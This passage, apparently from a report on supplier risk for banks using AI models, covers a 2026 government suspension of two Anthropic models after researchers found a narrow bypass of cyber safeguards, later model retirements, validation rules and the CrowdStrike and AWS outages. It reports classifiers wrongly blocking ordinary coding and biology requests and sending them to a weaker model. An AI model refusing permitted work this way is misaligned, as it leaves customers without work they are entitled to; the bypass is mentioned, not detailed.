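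David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* quotes Sacks calling this a "reasonable safety request". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, however, a person close to the company said officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

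Anthropic objected mainly that the bypass was too narrow to justify a recall. It tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could find the same software weaknesses. The researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. The company argued that nobody can currently make a model immune to bypasses, so if the government recalled every model with a narrow one, providers could hardly release anything new. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

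Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in the Amazon report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about what else an attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which Anthropic denies. The government has not published an analysis that would settle this. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it, because letters of this kind do not require such a review.

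Anthropic's case is therefore better documented, although nearly all the documents come from the company itself. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

For customers, the legal basis of the order may matter more than the details of the bypass. The Commerce Department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's new position novel and notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. If the new position stands, the department could withdraw another hosted model with a private letter that takes effect the same day. Kessler told Congress that AI companies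 now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### What customers lost

Software that requested Fable 5 by name stopped working. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported that API calls returned errors and that access through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds also ended. The site isn't a strong source. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrected the site's own false report that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks. But one would expect calls to a disabled model to return errors, and buying Fable 5 through a cloud provider could not preserve access once Anthropic had suspended it everywhere.

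Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a developer could change the model name in her program from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, and perhaps have it running again within minutes. She would still have to check that the program worked properly with Opus 4.8. Switching to another model from the same provider would not have helped if Anthropic's whole service had failed.

The clearest documented harm was to Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is the plaintiff's own description, and Legion could still use other Claude models. The UK's AI Security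 Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while evaluating them.

The accounts from Anthropic, Reuters and American Banker do not name a bank, insurer or airline whose services stopped. This is only weak evidence that none did, because firms rarely publicise such problems. Still, the withdrawal probably did little damage, because Fable 5 had gone on sale on a Tuesday and was withdrawn that Friday. A bank that tests every new model before using it, as JPMorgan does, is unlikely to have finished by then. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and a bank's lawyers would probably want to review that requirement before anyone sent the model a client's file.

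Air India's developers use Claude Code, one of the products that offered Fable 5. Any who had started using it could have switched back to another Claude model and continued working. A nationality check would not have preserved their access to Fable 5, because the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

JPMorgan probably stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's models because of licensing terms rather than the order. American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*, citing the Financial Times, attributed the decision to those terms, while Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *Banks to AI labs*, described it as part of the fallout from the order. The licensing explanation is more plausible because Goldman Sachs had taken the same step in April, two months before the order.

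The order seems to have changed some banks' plans. Banks outside the United States are trying to diversify their suppliers because they fear another sudden withdrawal, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. The article also cites rising costs as a reason. Diversifying can slow a bank down. Mike Pizzi, Morgan Stanley's head of technology and operations, recommended keeping systems flexible but said that accepting "a little bit of lock-in risk" can sometimes get a product to market faster, Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported.

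A second American provider would have been enough in June, when the order covered only one company's models. It might not be enough if the US government restricted every model above a certain level of ability, because a French bank that rents models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could lose access to all three. The government would find it much harder to cut off an open-weight model running on the bank's own servers, but that model might perform less well.

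### What came back on 1 July

To address the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to Fable 5 and blocks those that look dangerous. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

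False alarms are partly deliberate. An attacker and the engineer responsible for fixing a login system might use the same words to ask for a weakness in it, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through. It had already made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a bank's developers send 10,000 legitimate coding requests a day to Fable 5, and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of them. Opus 4.8 then answers those 300 requests. If Fable 5 solves 90% of the problems and Opus 4.8 solves 80%, the overall success rate falls only from 90% to 89.7%, which the bank might not notice. But many of the flagged requests are likely to involve logins, encryption and payment approvals, because that work resembles hacking. The bank could end up using the weaker model mainly on its most sensitive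 code.

A developer who sees the notice can check the answer more carefully. In an automated process, the notice helps only if the bank's software records it and acts on it. Otherwise, the bank may not realize that it is running two models.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even before the suspension, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. These results predate Anthropic's new classifier, so they cannot show how much difference it made. To find out, a bank would need to run the same set of its own requests before and after the change.

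The safeguards continued to change after Fable 5 returned. The model had launched with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions, which would have affected a health insurer that wanted it to read medical claims. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. By then, the fallback model was a newer one, Opus 5. The insurer might have had most of its claims read by one model in early July and by another in late August, without changing anything itself. The 85% figure applies only to biology and does not measure false alarms in coding.

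### The same order after a year of use

An order like this could do much more damage if it applied to a model that firms had relied on for a year. Suppose the bank from the first section, which uses a model to sort payment disputes, receives 2,000 disputes each working day. Before it had the model, 40 employees each sorted 50 disputes a day. A year after the bank started using the model, 30 of them have moved to other jobs.

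The order arrives on a Friday evening. On Monday, the remaining ten employees sort 500 disputes, leaving 1,500 for the next day. There are 12 working days between 12 June and 1 July, so at that rate the backlog reaches 18,000. Some of those disputes are real frauds, and the customers are waiting for their money.

When the model returns with a new classifier, the bank has to check that the model still sorts disputes correctly, because disputes about stolen passwords may now trigger the safeguards. If the check takes five working days, the backlog reaches 25,500 before the model can start on it.

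A bank that had already tested a fallback could switch over the weekend and start Monday with no backlog. A bank that had chosen a fallback but never tested it might need a week, leaving 7,500 disputes unsorted. There was no notice period, so the difference comes mostly from the work each bank had done before the order.

A year-old model may be less likely to face an order like the one in June, which concerned two models at the frontier. After a year, there would probably be more capable systems and several adequate substitutes. But researchers would also have had a year to look for bypasses, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that defeats its safeguards broadly. A government might have a stronger reason to act against an old model with a serious bypass than it had against Fable 5.

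### Mythos 5 and access by vetting

Anthropic provided Mythos 5 only to organisations it had approved, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began in April 2026 with an earlier Mythos model, which members used to look for weaknesses in their own systems. JPMorgan was a publicly named launch partner, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. It is not clear which of these banks had received Mythos 5 when the order came.

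Losing such a model would interrupt a bank's search for weaknesses, though not its payments, and attackers could keep looking with whatever tools they had. The shutdown set back the cyber defences of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of named entities. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* explains that the exemption also covered those entities' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Because the government had approved whole organisations, Anthropic no longer had to establish each user's nationality, the problem that had forced the worldwide shutdown. Fable 5, with its hundreds of millions of potential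 users, had no comparable list and stayed unavailable until the controls ended.

Firms may not always get an exemption of this kind. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers' customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Most company systems grant access according to a person's job. Under a nationality rule, two analysts at a bank in New York could do the same work, but only the American could use the model. The bank would need to add citizenship to its access records and keep it accurate. It would also have to decide what happens when an AI agent works for both analysts.

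Vetting continued after the order ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to give more of the programme's American and international partners access to Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on 26 June that it would first release its next models to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The developer called the arrangement short-term. While it lasts, a bank may be unable to obtain the strongest model at any price.

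Pérez-Cruz (2026), writing for the Bank for International Settlements in *A Mythos moment?*, argues that the effect of frontier AI on systemic cyber risk depends partly on who can use the most advanced tools. Large American banks received Mythos early, while the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks without it to prepare for attacks anyway. Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, said that "lack of access is no excuse for doing nothing," according to the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026).

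Larger banks have shared some of their findings with smaller ones. If JPMorgan finds a flaw in a database program that thousands of banks use, all of them can install the fix. But a regional bank may also run a payments program that its own staff wrote in the 1990s, and other banks won't find the flaws in that program.

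## When a model is retired or replaced

Most models leave the market with more warning than Claude Fable 5 had. The provider announces an end date, usually names a successor, and gives customers a few weeks or months to move. Changing the model's name in a program takes minutes, but most of the work is finding every place that uses the old model and checking that the new one does each job well enough.

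### GPT-5.4 leaves Codex

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 and a smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, would leave its coding agent, Codex, on 31 August. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, recommended two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, as replacements. GPT-5.4 had come out on 5 March, according to 9to5Mac, so it left Codex less than six months after its release.

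The change applied only to people who signed in to Codex with a ChatGPT account. Those who used an API key, a code that identifies a paying customer's software, could continue with GPT-5.4. Two developers at the same bank could therefore lose the same model on different dates. OpenAI made a similar distinction in February, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it in the API, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains.

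Keeping an old model available uses computing capacity. *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, reported that OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 to simplify its systems, since the model accounted for less than 1% of production use. A bank that switches models slowly because it tests them carefully is more likely than most customers to still be using a model when its share falls that low.

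### The Cursor cut-off that did not happen

A provider can also withdraw its models from one customer while still selling them to others. OpenAI planned to do this to Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between several developers' models. SpaceX, which also owns the model developer xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

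Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November and would not supply any future models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since Codex competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) said the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument".

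Cursor's customers had other models to use. Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, and a Cursor co-founder said the company was talking to OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). IDC noted that developers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. A bank with a direct OpenAI contract might therefore have kept its access, if its security team allowed it.

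On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build. The agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI did not explain why it reversed its decision. Clubic relayed unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing.

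A bank that used Cursor had no part in this dispute and no contractual right to stop it. European law would not have helped much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider cuts them off. The bank can at least ask its software vendors which events, such as a takeover, would let their model suppliers cancel.

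Waiting for an extension would also have been risky, since it came on the day of the planned cut-off. A bank that prepared did some unnecessary work, but much of it, such as listing its uses of the model and writing tests, would be useful for the next replacement.

### How much notice customers get

Notice periods vary even within one company. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reported 90 days' notice for o3, an older reasoning model, but 30 for GPT-4.5. The table compares these with the two cases above.

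| What customers would lose | Planned end in 2026 | Notice | Access through OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 27 June | 30 days | Already ended |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 26 August | 90 days | Continued for the time being |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, with a ChatGPT account | 31 August | 31 days | Continued |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 12 November, later cancelled | 76 days | Possible with the developer's own key |

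These periods cover planned changes to products. They don't bind a government that orders a withdrawal, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

Providers also retire the interfaces that programs use to reach a model. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI set 26 August as the end date for its Assistants API. Developers had to move to two newer interfaces, so a firm's engineers had to rewrite the code that sent requests and could not simply choose another model.

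### Fixed versions and moving names

Each request a bank's software sends to a model includes the model's name. Some names refer to one fixed version and often include its release date. Others refer to whichever version the provider currently designates as latest, so the model can change without any change to the bank's software.

A model name that the provider redirects to newer versions saves users work and brings improvements sooner. However, a bank that tests its dispute sorter on Monday may be running a different model on Tuesday, and Monday's results would no longer apply. With a fixed version, the bank can choose when to change, up to the day the provider retires that version. If it waits until then, the whole change comes at once, and any program that still requests the old version may stop working.

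For a process that affects a bank's customers, a fixed model version is usually better because the bank can test the replacement before switching. However, the service can still change under a fixed version. Anthropic's safety classifiers changed which requests Fable 5 answered, even though Anthropic's customers were still asking for the same model.

Staff who use a chat product have less control. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says business workspaces move to the newest models automatically, although administrators can turn on some older ones for a limited transition period. New models may also reach staff before the bank can test them in its own software. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* says the model launched in ChatGPT and Codex before the API.

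*The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI moved existing conversations from retired models to GPT-5.5 equivalents without telling users. Members of the UK's Artificial Intelligence Consortium said that firms may have little control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. They saw this as a possible source of correlated risk, since one update can reach many firms at once.

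### What validation requires

Banks already have rules for changing a model, written mostly for the statistical models that estimate losses or set prices. In the UK, these are in Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), which came into force in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, wrote it for banks only. The PRA expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, grade them by risk, have people independent of the developers test them, and validate a model again after a material change.

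The best-known American guidance is SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It divided validation into checking that the model's design makes sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what happened. UK firms were still citing the letter as the American approach in late 2025.

SR 11-7 and SS1/23 define a model differently. SR 11-7 covered methods that produce quantitative estimates. A language model that scores a dispute from 1 to 100 fits that definition, but one that drafts a letter to the cardholder fits it poorly. SS1/23 also covers qualitative outputs, so generated text fits its definition better. It is less clear how SS1/23 applies to the rest of a system, and members of the Consortium discussed whether and how it covers prompts and the software that retrieves documents. If a bank rewrites a prompt to suit a new model, that edit could change the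 results as much as the new model does.

The check on a model's design is the hardest part to carry over to language models. In a traditional credit score, a validator can see that a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 40 points and judge whether that is reasonable. A language model has no equivalent line to inspect. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three roundtables it held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex AI, and they expected the current approach to become unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread.

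Several participants proposed more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the whole system's results. In SR 11-7's terms, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis would make up for a weaker evaluation of conceptual soundness. For the dispute sorter, a guardrail might be a rule that sends every claim above £5,000 to a person, whatever the model recommends.

These firms benefit from validation they can complete quickly, but their technical point is sound, since even researchers often can't trace a frontier model's answers to their causes. The proposal's weakness is that tests only find the kinds of failure they include. If none of the test disputes involves a customer whose relative stole the card, good results are weak evidence of how the model will handle those cases. Monitoring may also miss errors that nobody reports. One member of the Consortium suggested that errors may become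 hard to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms may then need to monitor individual components of a system in real time, rather than its outputs.

Most participants did not want detailed AI-specific rules yet, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Some asked regulators to share examples of good and bad practice instead. Such examples would help a bank replace a model, because it currently has to decide for itself how many tests justify the change.

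### Replacing a model step by step

Suppose the provider of the bank's dispute-sorting model announces that it will retire the model. The bank first needs to list everything that uses it. In its notice about GPT-5.4, OpenAI told customers to check workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. The bank also has to ask its software vendors whether their products call the same model. A report that runs only at the end of each quarter is easy to overlook, and it might not fail until weeks after the cut-off.

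The next step is to run a fixed set of test cases through both models. Suppose the bank has 500 old disputes for which it knows the right priority. The old model gets 470 right and the new one gets 475, because it corrects 20 of the old model's mistakes and makes 15 new ones. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time by chance, so the test doesn't show that the new model is better. The 15 new mistakes matter more than the difference in scores. If six of them are real frauds ranked as minor, the bank has a reason to reject the new model even though it got more cases right.

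The bank can then adjust the prompts and tools. The new model may need more explicit instructions, or it may write "high priority" where the bank's software expects the number 1. After these changes, the bank should test again on disputes the engineers didn't use when making them. Otherwise, engineers may keep rewriting the prompt to suit those 500 cases and learn little about how the model handles other disputes.

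Test cases go out of date, so the bank also sends each new dispute to both the old and new models, but shows employees only the old model's ranking. If the bank receives 2,000 disputes a day and the models disagree on 5%, staff have 100 cases a day to examine. They should also sample cases where the models agree, because both may be wrong. If the models are agents that can issue refunds, the new agent's actions have to go to a simulated system, because otherwise the customer might be paid twice.

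A bank can run the old and new models side by side only until the old one is retired. If it starts comparing them after that date, it has lost its best benchmark, unless it saved enough of the old model's answers.

Someone independent of the project then approves or refuses the change. The approval record should include the exact model version, prompts, test results and known weaknesses, so an investigator can later work out which system handled a particular dispute. The bank can send 5% of disputes to the new model at first and increase the share if the results remain good.

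Finally, the bank needs a fallback, because it can't reinstall a model that its provider has switched off. The fallback could be a tested model from another provider, an open-weight model or enough trained employees. Codex users could temporarily go back to GPT-5.4 because it was still available in the API, but only if they had an API key and permission to use it.

### How many people it takes

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, or about 54 working days. Suppose a bank had the same notice for a model with 120 uses, and spent the first 12 working days finding them all. If each use took three person-days to test and approve, the bank would need about nine full-time testers to complete the 360 person-days of work in the remaining 42 working days.

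If the bank had an up-to-date list of its uses of the model, it could start testing on the first day and would need only seven testers. OpenAI gave a month's notice, about 21 working days, for GPT-5.4 in Codex. If the bank had that much notice but first had to search for its uses of the model, it would have nine working days left for testing and would need 40 testers.

The bank could also spend less time testing uses where a mistake does little harm. If 20 of the 120 uses are important and take ten days each to test, and the other 100 take half a day each, the total falls to 250 person-days. Six testers could finish in 42 days, and each important use would get more than three times as much testing time as before.

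The work also recurs. If providers retire the bank's models every six months, the 360 person-days become 720 a year, enough work for more than three full-time employees. Banks that budget for a single migration may need a permanent team.

### Choosing a fallback from public scores

Testing every possible replacement would be expensive. The July 2026 paper *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, by Blair Hudson of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, proposes using public test results to draw up a shortlist. This helps because a bank often has to complete security and supplier checks on a model before it can run its own tests.

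The method combines 452 public benchmarks covering 288 models. It maps each benchmark to general work activities, such as processing information, and those activities to 38 areas of banking. It then weights each benchmark by multiplying three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how well the benchmark still separates the best models, how many recent models have been tested on it, and whether the newest ones have. A benchmark that separates models well (0.9) but has few results (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054.

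The method then compares every pair of models on each benchmark they share and counts a win for the higher scorer. It converts the results to a scale on which the average model scores 50 and ten points equal one standard deviation. A model that scores 60 is roughly in the top sixth. A fallback that scores ten points below the usual model is therefore much weaker relative to other models, while a two-point gap is small.

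Hudson compared the rankings under four versions of the weighting formula. They stayed similar, with average correlations above 0.90 (1 would mean identical order). He also tested removing individual factors, compared the banking rankings with an overall ranking, and measured how many models had enough results in each area. These checks show that the rankings are fairly stable, but they don't test whether a bank that switched to the recommended fallback would get good results.

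It might not in every case. In the paper's scheme, the scores for trade banking and wholesale trading both depend only on one activity, analysing data or information, so each model gets the same score for both. The benchmarks for that activity include mathematics and physics olympiads, and a model could do well on those but still misread a letter of credit.

Public tests of compliance work are scarce, and many of the scores come from the models' own developers. The method also counts a win by 0.1 percentage points the same as a win by 20. Data updates typically move established models' scores by less than two points, so a bank that accepts a two-point gap may be setting its limit close to the size of those routine changes.

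The paper presents the scores as a screening tool and recommends basing the final choice on tests built for the particular use. That seems right. The method could cut 288 candidates to five, but the bank would still need to run its 500 disputes through each one.

### Who has the stronger hand on price

The cost of moving also affects what a provider can charge. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, warns that banks could face higher prices if a few AI companies become dominant, especially as investors press OpenAI and Anthropic for profits. Eastern Eye, which summarised the analysis, reports that Moody's also thinks banks have some protection because they have experience negotiating technology contracts, keep their own data, and can use open models or several providers.

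Recent prices have moved in both directions. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token in the API as GPT-5.4, which was seven weeks older, 9to5Mac reported. The new model used fewer tokens for the same coding tasks, so their cost rose by only about 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. This implies about 40% fewer tokens, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A bank that mainly feeds long contracts to the model could see its bill nearly double, because the contracts don't get shorter. But on 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

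A bank's bargaining power depends on how cheaply it can switch providers. Suppose it spends £1 million a year on a model and the provider raises the price by 20%. Moving the 120 uses to a competitor at the old price would save £200,000 a year. At £600 a day, the 360 person-days of testing would cost £216,000, which the bank would take about 13 months to recover. If the competitor's model might be retired in six months, the bank will probably keep its current provider and pay the higher price.

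The calculation changes when the provider retires the model, because the bank then has to test a replacement anyway. If testing takes two days per use for the provider's successor model and three for the competitor's model, switching providers adds only 120 person-days of work, or £72,000. The bank would recover that in under five months. A retirement notice is therefore a good time to ask other providers for a price.

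Keeping its own data gives a bank only limited help in switching models, because much of the cost is in adapting prompts and tools and in testing. The data does help with testing, since a bank with records of thousands of past disputes and their outcomes can find out within days whether a cheaper model is good enough. A bank without such records has to rely on the provider's claims.

Open-weight models have no retirement deadline, and they limit what providers can charge for work that open models do well. Hudson's data show that the gap between the best open and proprietary models narrowed up to June 2026, and that open models were competitive or ahead in several areas of banking. The same doubts about public scores apply to these results, and the bank would have to pay for its own computing and engineers to run an open model.

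Moody's warning is more persuasive for agents than for chat assistants. Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said switching providers may become harder as firms use models in agents throughout their core processes. An employee can start using another chat assistant the same afternoon, but a firm that replaces the model in an agent connected to 15 internal systems has to retest the agent with all of them.

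Banks could also negotiate better terms before they depend on a model. Roundtable participants said that AI providers' uneven knowledge of financial regulation slowed contract talks, and several suggested that the Bank of England bring the two industries together to agree minimum standards. A minimum notice period would be a useful standard. With six months' notice instead of one, the bank with 120 uses would need about four testers instead of 40.

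## When a shared supplier fails: the CrowdStrike update and later outages

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers. It disrupted banks, airlines, hospitals and emergency phone lines, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). No AI model caused the crash. CrowdStrike's product contains AI, but the faulty file belonged to a separate, rule-based part. The case is still useful here because one supplier's mistake disrupted banks and airlines at the same time, and some customers recovered much faster than others.

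### How one file stopped eight million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. Between releases, CrowdStrike sends out small data files that describe new attack patterns. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of these files and to a mismatch that had been in the program since February.

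The February release added a check for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The check's definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every file had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read a 21st value. The file of 19 July had a specific pattern there. Falcon tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

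CrowdStrike had tested the new check, but its 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard. The separate tool that examined each new file before release was also built on the assumption that the program supplied 21 inputs. CrowdStrike then released the file without a staged rollout. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that 8.5 million computers crashed. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of machines, about 85,000 might have crashed instead.

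A bank's own testing would probably not have helped. It might have tested and approved a version of Falcon, but new data files kept arriving afterward. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over when and where these files are installed. A firm that rents a fixed version of a model has a similar problem, since the provider can change the safety filters around it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The internet company Cloudflare had a similar failure in November 2025, when a configuration file grew larger than expected and caused crashes across its network, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

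### Why people had to repair the machines by hand

Falcon loads early when a computer starts so that it can catch malware that also starts early. An affected computer could therefore crash again before it could download a corrected file. Delta Air Lines said its IT staff had to repair and reboot each affected system manually, then wait for the applications to synchronise with each other, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

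Delta had to reset 40,000 servers. At 15 minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours of work, or 25 hours without a break for 400 technicians. ITPro reports that about 97% of affected devices worldwide were working again by 24 July, which would leave roughly 255,000 still down after five days. By 29 July, CrowdStrike put the number of computers running Falcon at about 99% of its level before the update, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

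An outage at a model provider is easier to repair. The customers' own computers keep running, and once the provider fixes its service, everyone can use it again. But each customer still has to clear the work that piled up in the meantime, which was a large part of Delta's difficulty.

### Why Delta took five days

American Airlines had largely recovered by the evening of 19 July and cancelled only 51 mainline flights the next day, according to Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*. United took three days to recover and cancelled more than 1,400 flights, while Delta took five days and cancelled about 7,000. On Monday 22 July, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, while American, United and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200, Fortune (2024) reported. Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and had relatively few cancellations.

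One reason was that Delta ran about 60% of its most important applications, and their backup systems, on Windows. A second Windows server protects an airline if the first one breaks down, but not if an update crashes both.

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, blamed most of the delay on a crew-tracking tool. To restart its schedule, an airline has to know where its pilots and cabin crew are. Cancelled flights leave crews in the wrong cities and change the plans for their next flights. Bastian said the tool could not process so many changes. Delta had aircraft and crews but could not match them quickly enough.

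Nearly full flights made the disruption worse. Bastian said that more than 90% of seats were already sold that weekend, the busiest of the summer. A 180-seat aircraft that is 90% full has 18 empty seats, so rebooking the 162 passengers from one cancelled flight would fill nine others.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. A lawyer for Microsoft wrote that Delta, unlike its competitors, had apparently not modernised its IT. Delta blamed CrowdStrike for sending a mass of incomplete data into the crew-tracking system. Both companies were then preparing for a legal fight. Daniel Stecher, an executive at the airline software company IBS, said that who was on shift could also have mattered.

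American's recovery suggests that exposure to the faulty update does not fully explain Delta's prolonged disruption. American's chief executive, Robert Isom, credited early action to keep track of aircraft and crews, though the airline gave few details. There is fairly strong evidence that Delta's crew-tracking tool prolonged its disruption, but it is much less clear whether the tool fell behind mainly because of old technology, the number of Windows servers or bad luck.

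In a company filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), Delta estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue and spent $170 million on passengers' expenses, crews and other costs, but saved $50 million on fuel. That is a net cost of $500 million, or about $71,000 per cancelled flight. Delta also said it was pursuing CrowdStrike and Microsoft for at least that amount. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its case against CrowdStrike, and the case was still running in January 2026. Even a customer with a strong claim may have to bear the loss for years.

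### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. It began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on.

Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. For reliability, AWS runs three independent copies of the program that updates these addresses. On 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the directory entry empty. This fault could not have happened with a single copy. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers had to repair it manually.

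Engineers restored DynamoDB in under three hours and spent most of the remaining time dealing with the consequences. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines it manages, and it tried to re-register them all. There were so many that registrations expired before the system could finish them, and they went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Delta's crew-tracking system had also been unable to catch up with its backlog after the original fault was over.

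Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, so some customers may have noticed little. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among those affected. AWS's report names no banks or airlines.

It does describe problems at Amazon Connect, a service for running call centres. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. An airline that plans to send passengers to staff when its chatbot fails should check where its phone system runs. If the chatbot and phone system run in the same Amazon region, passengers could lose both at once.

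### How long model providers have been down

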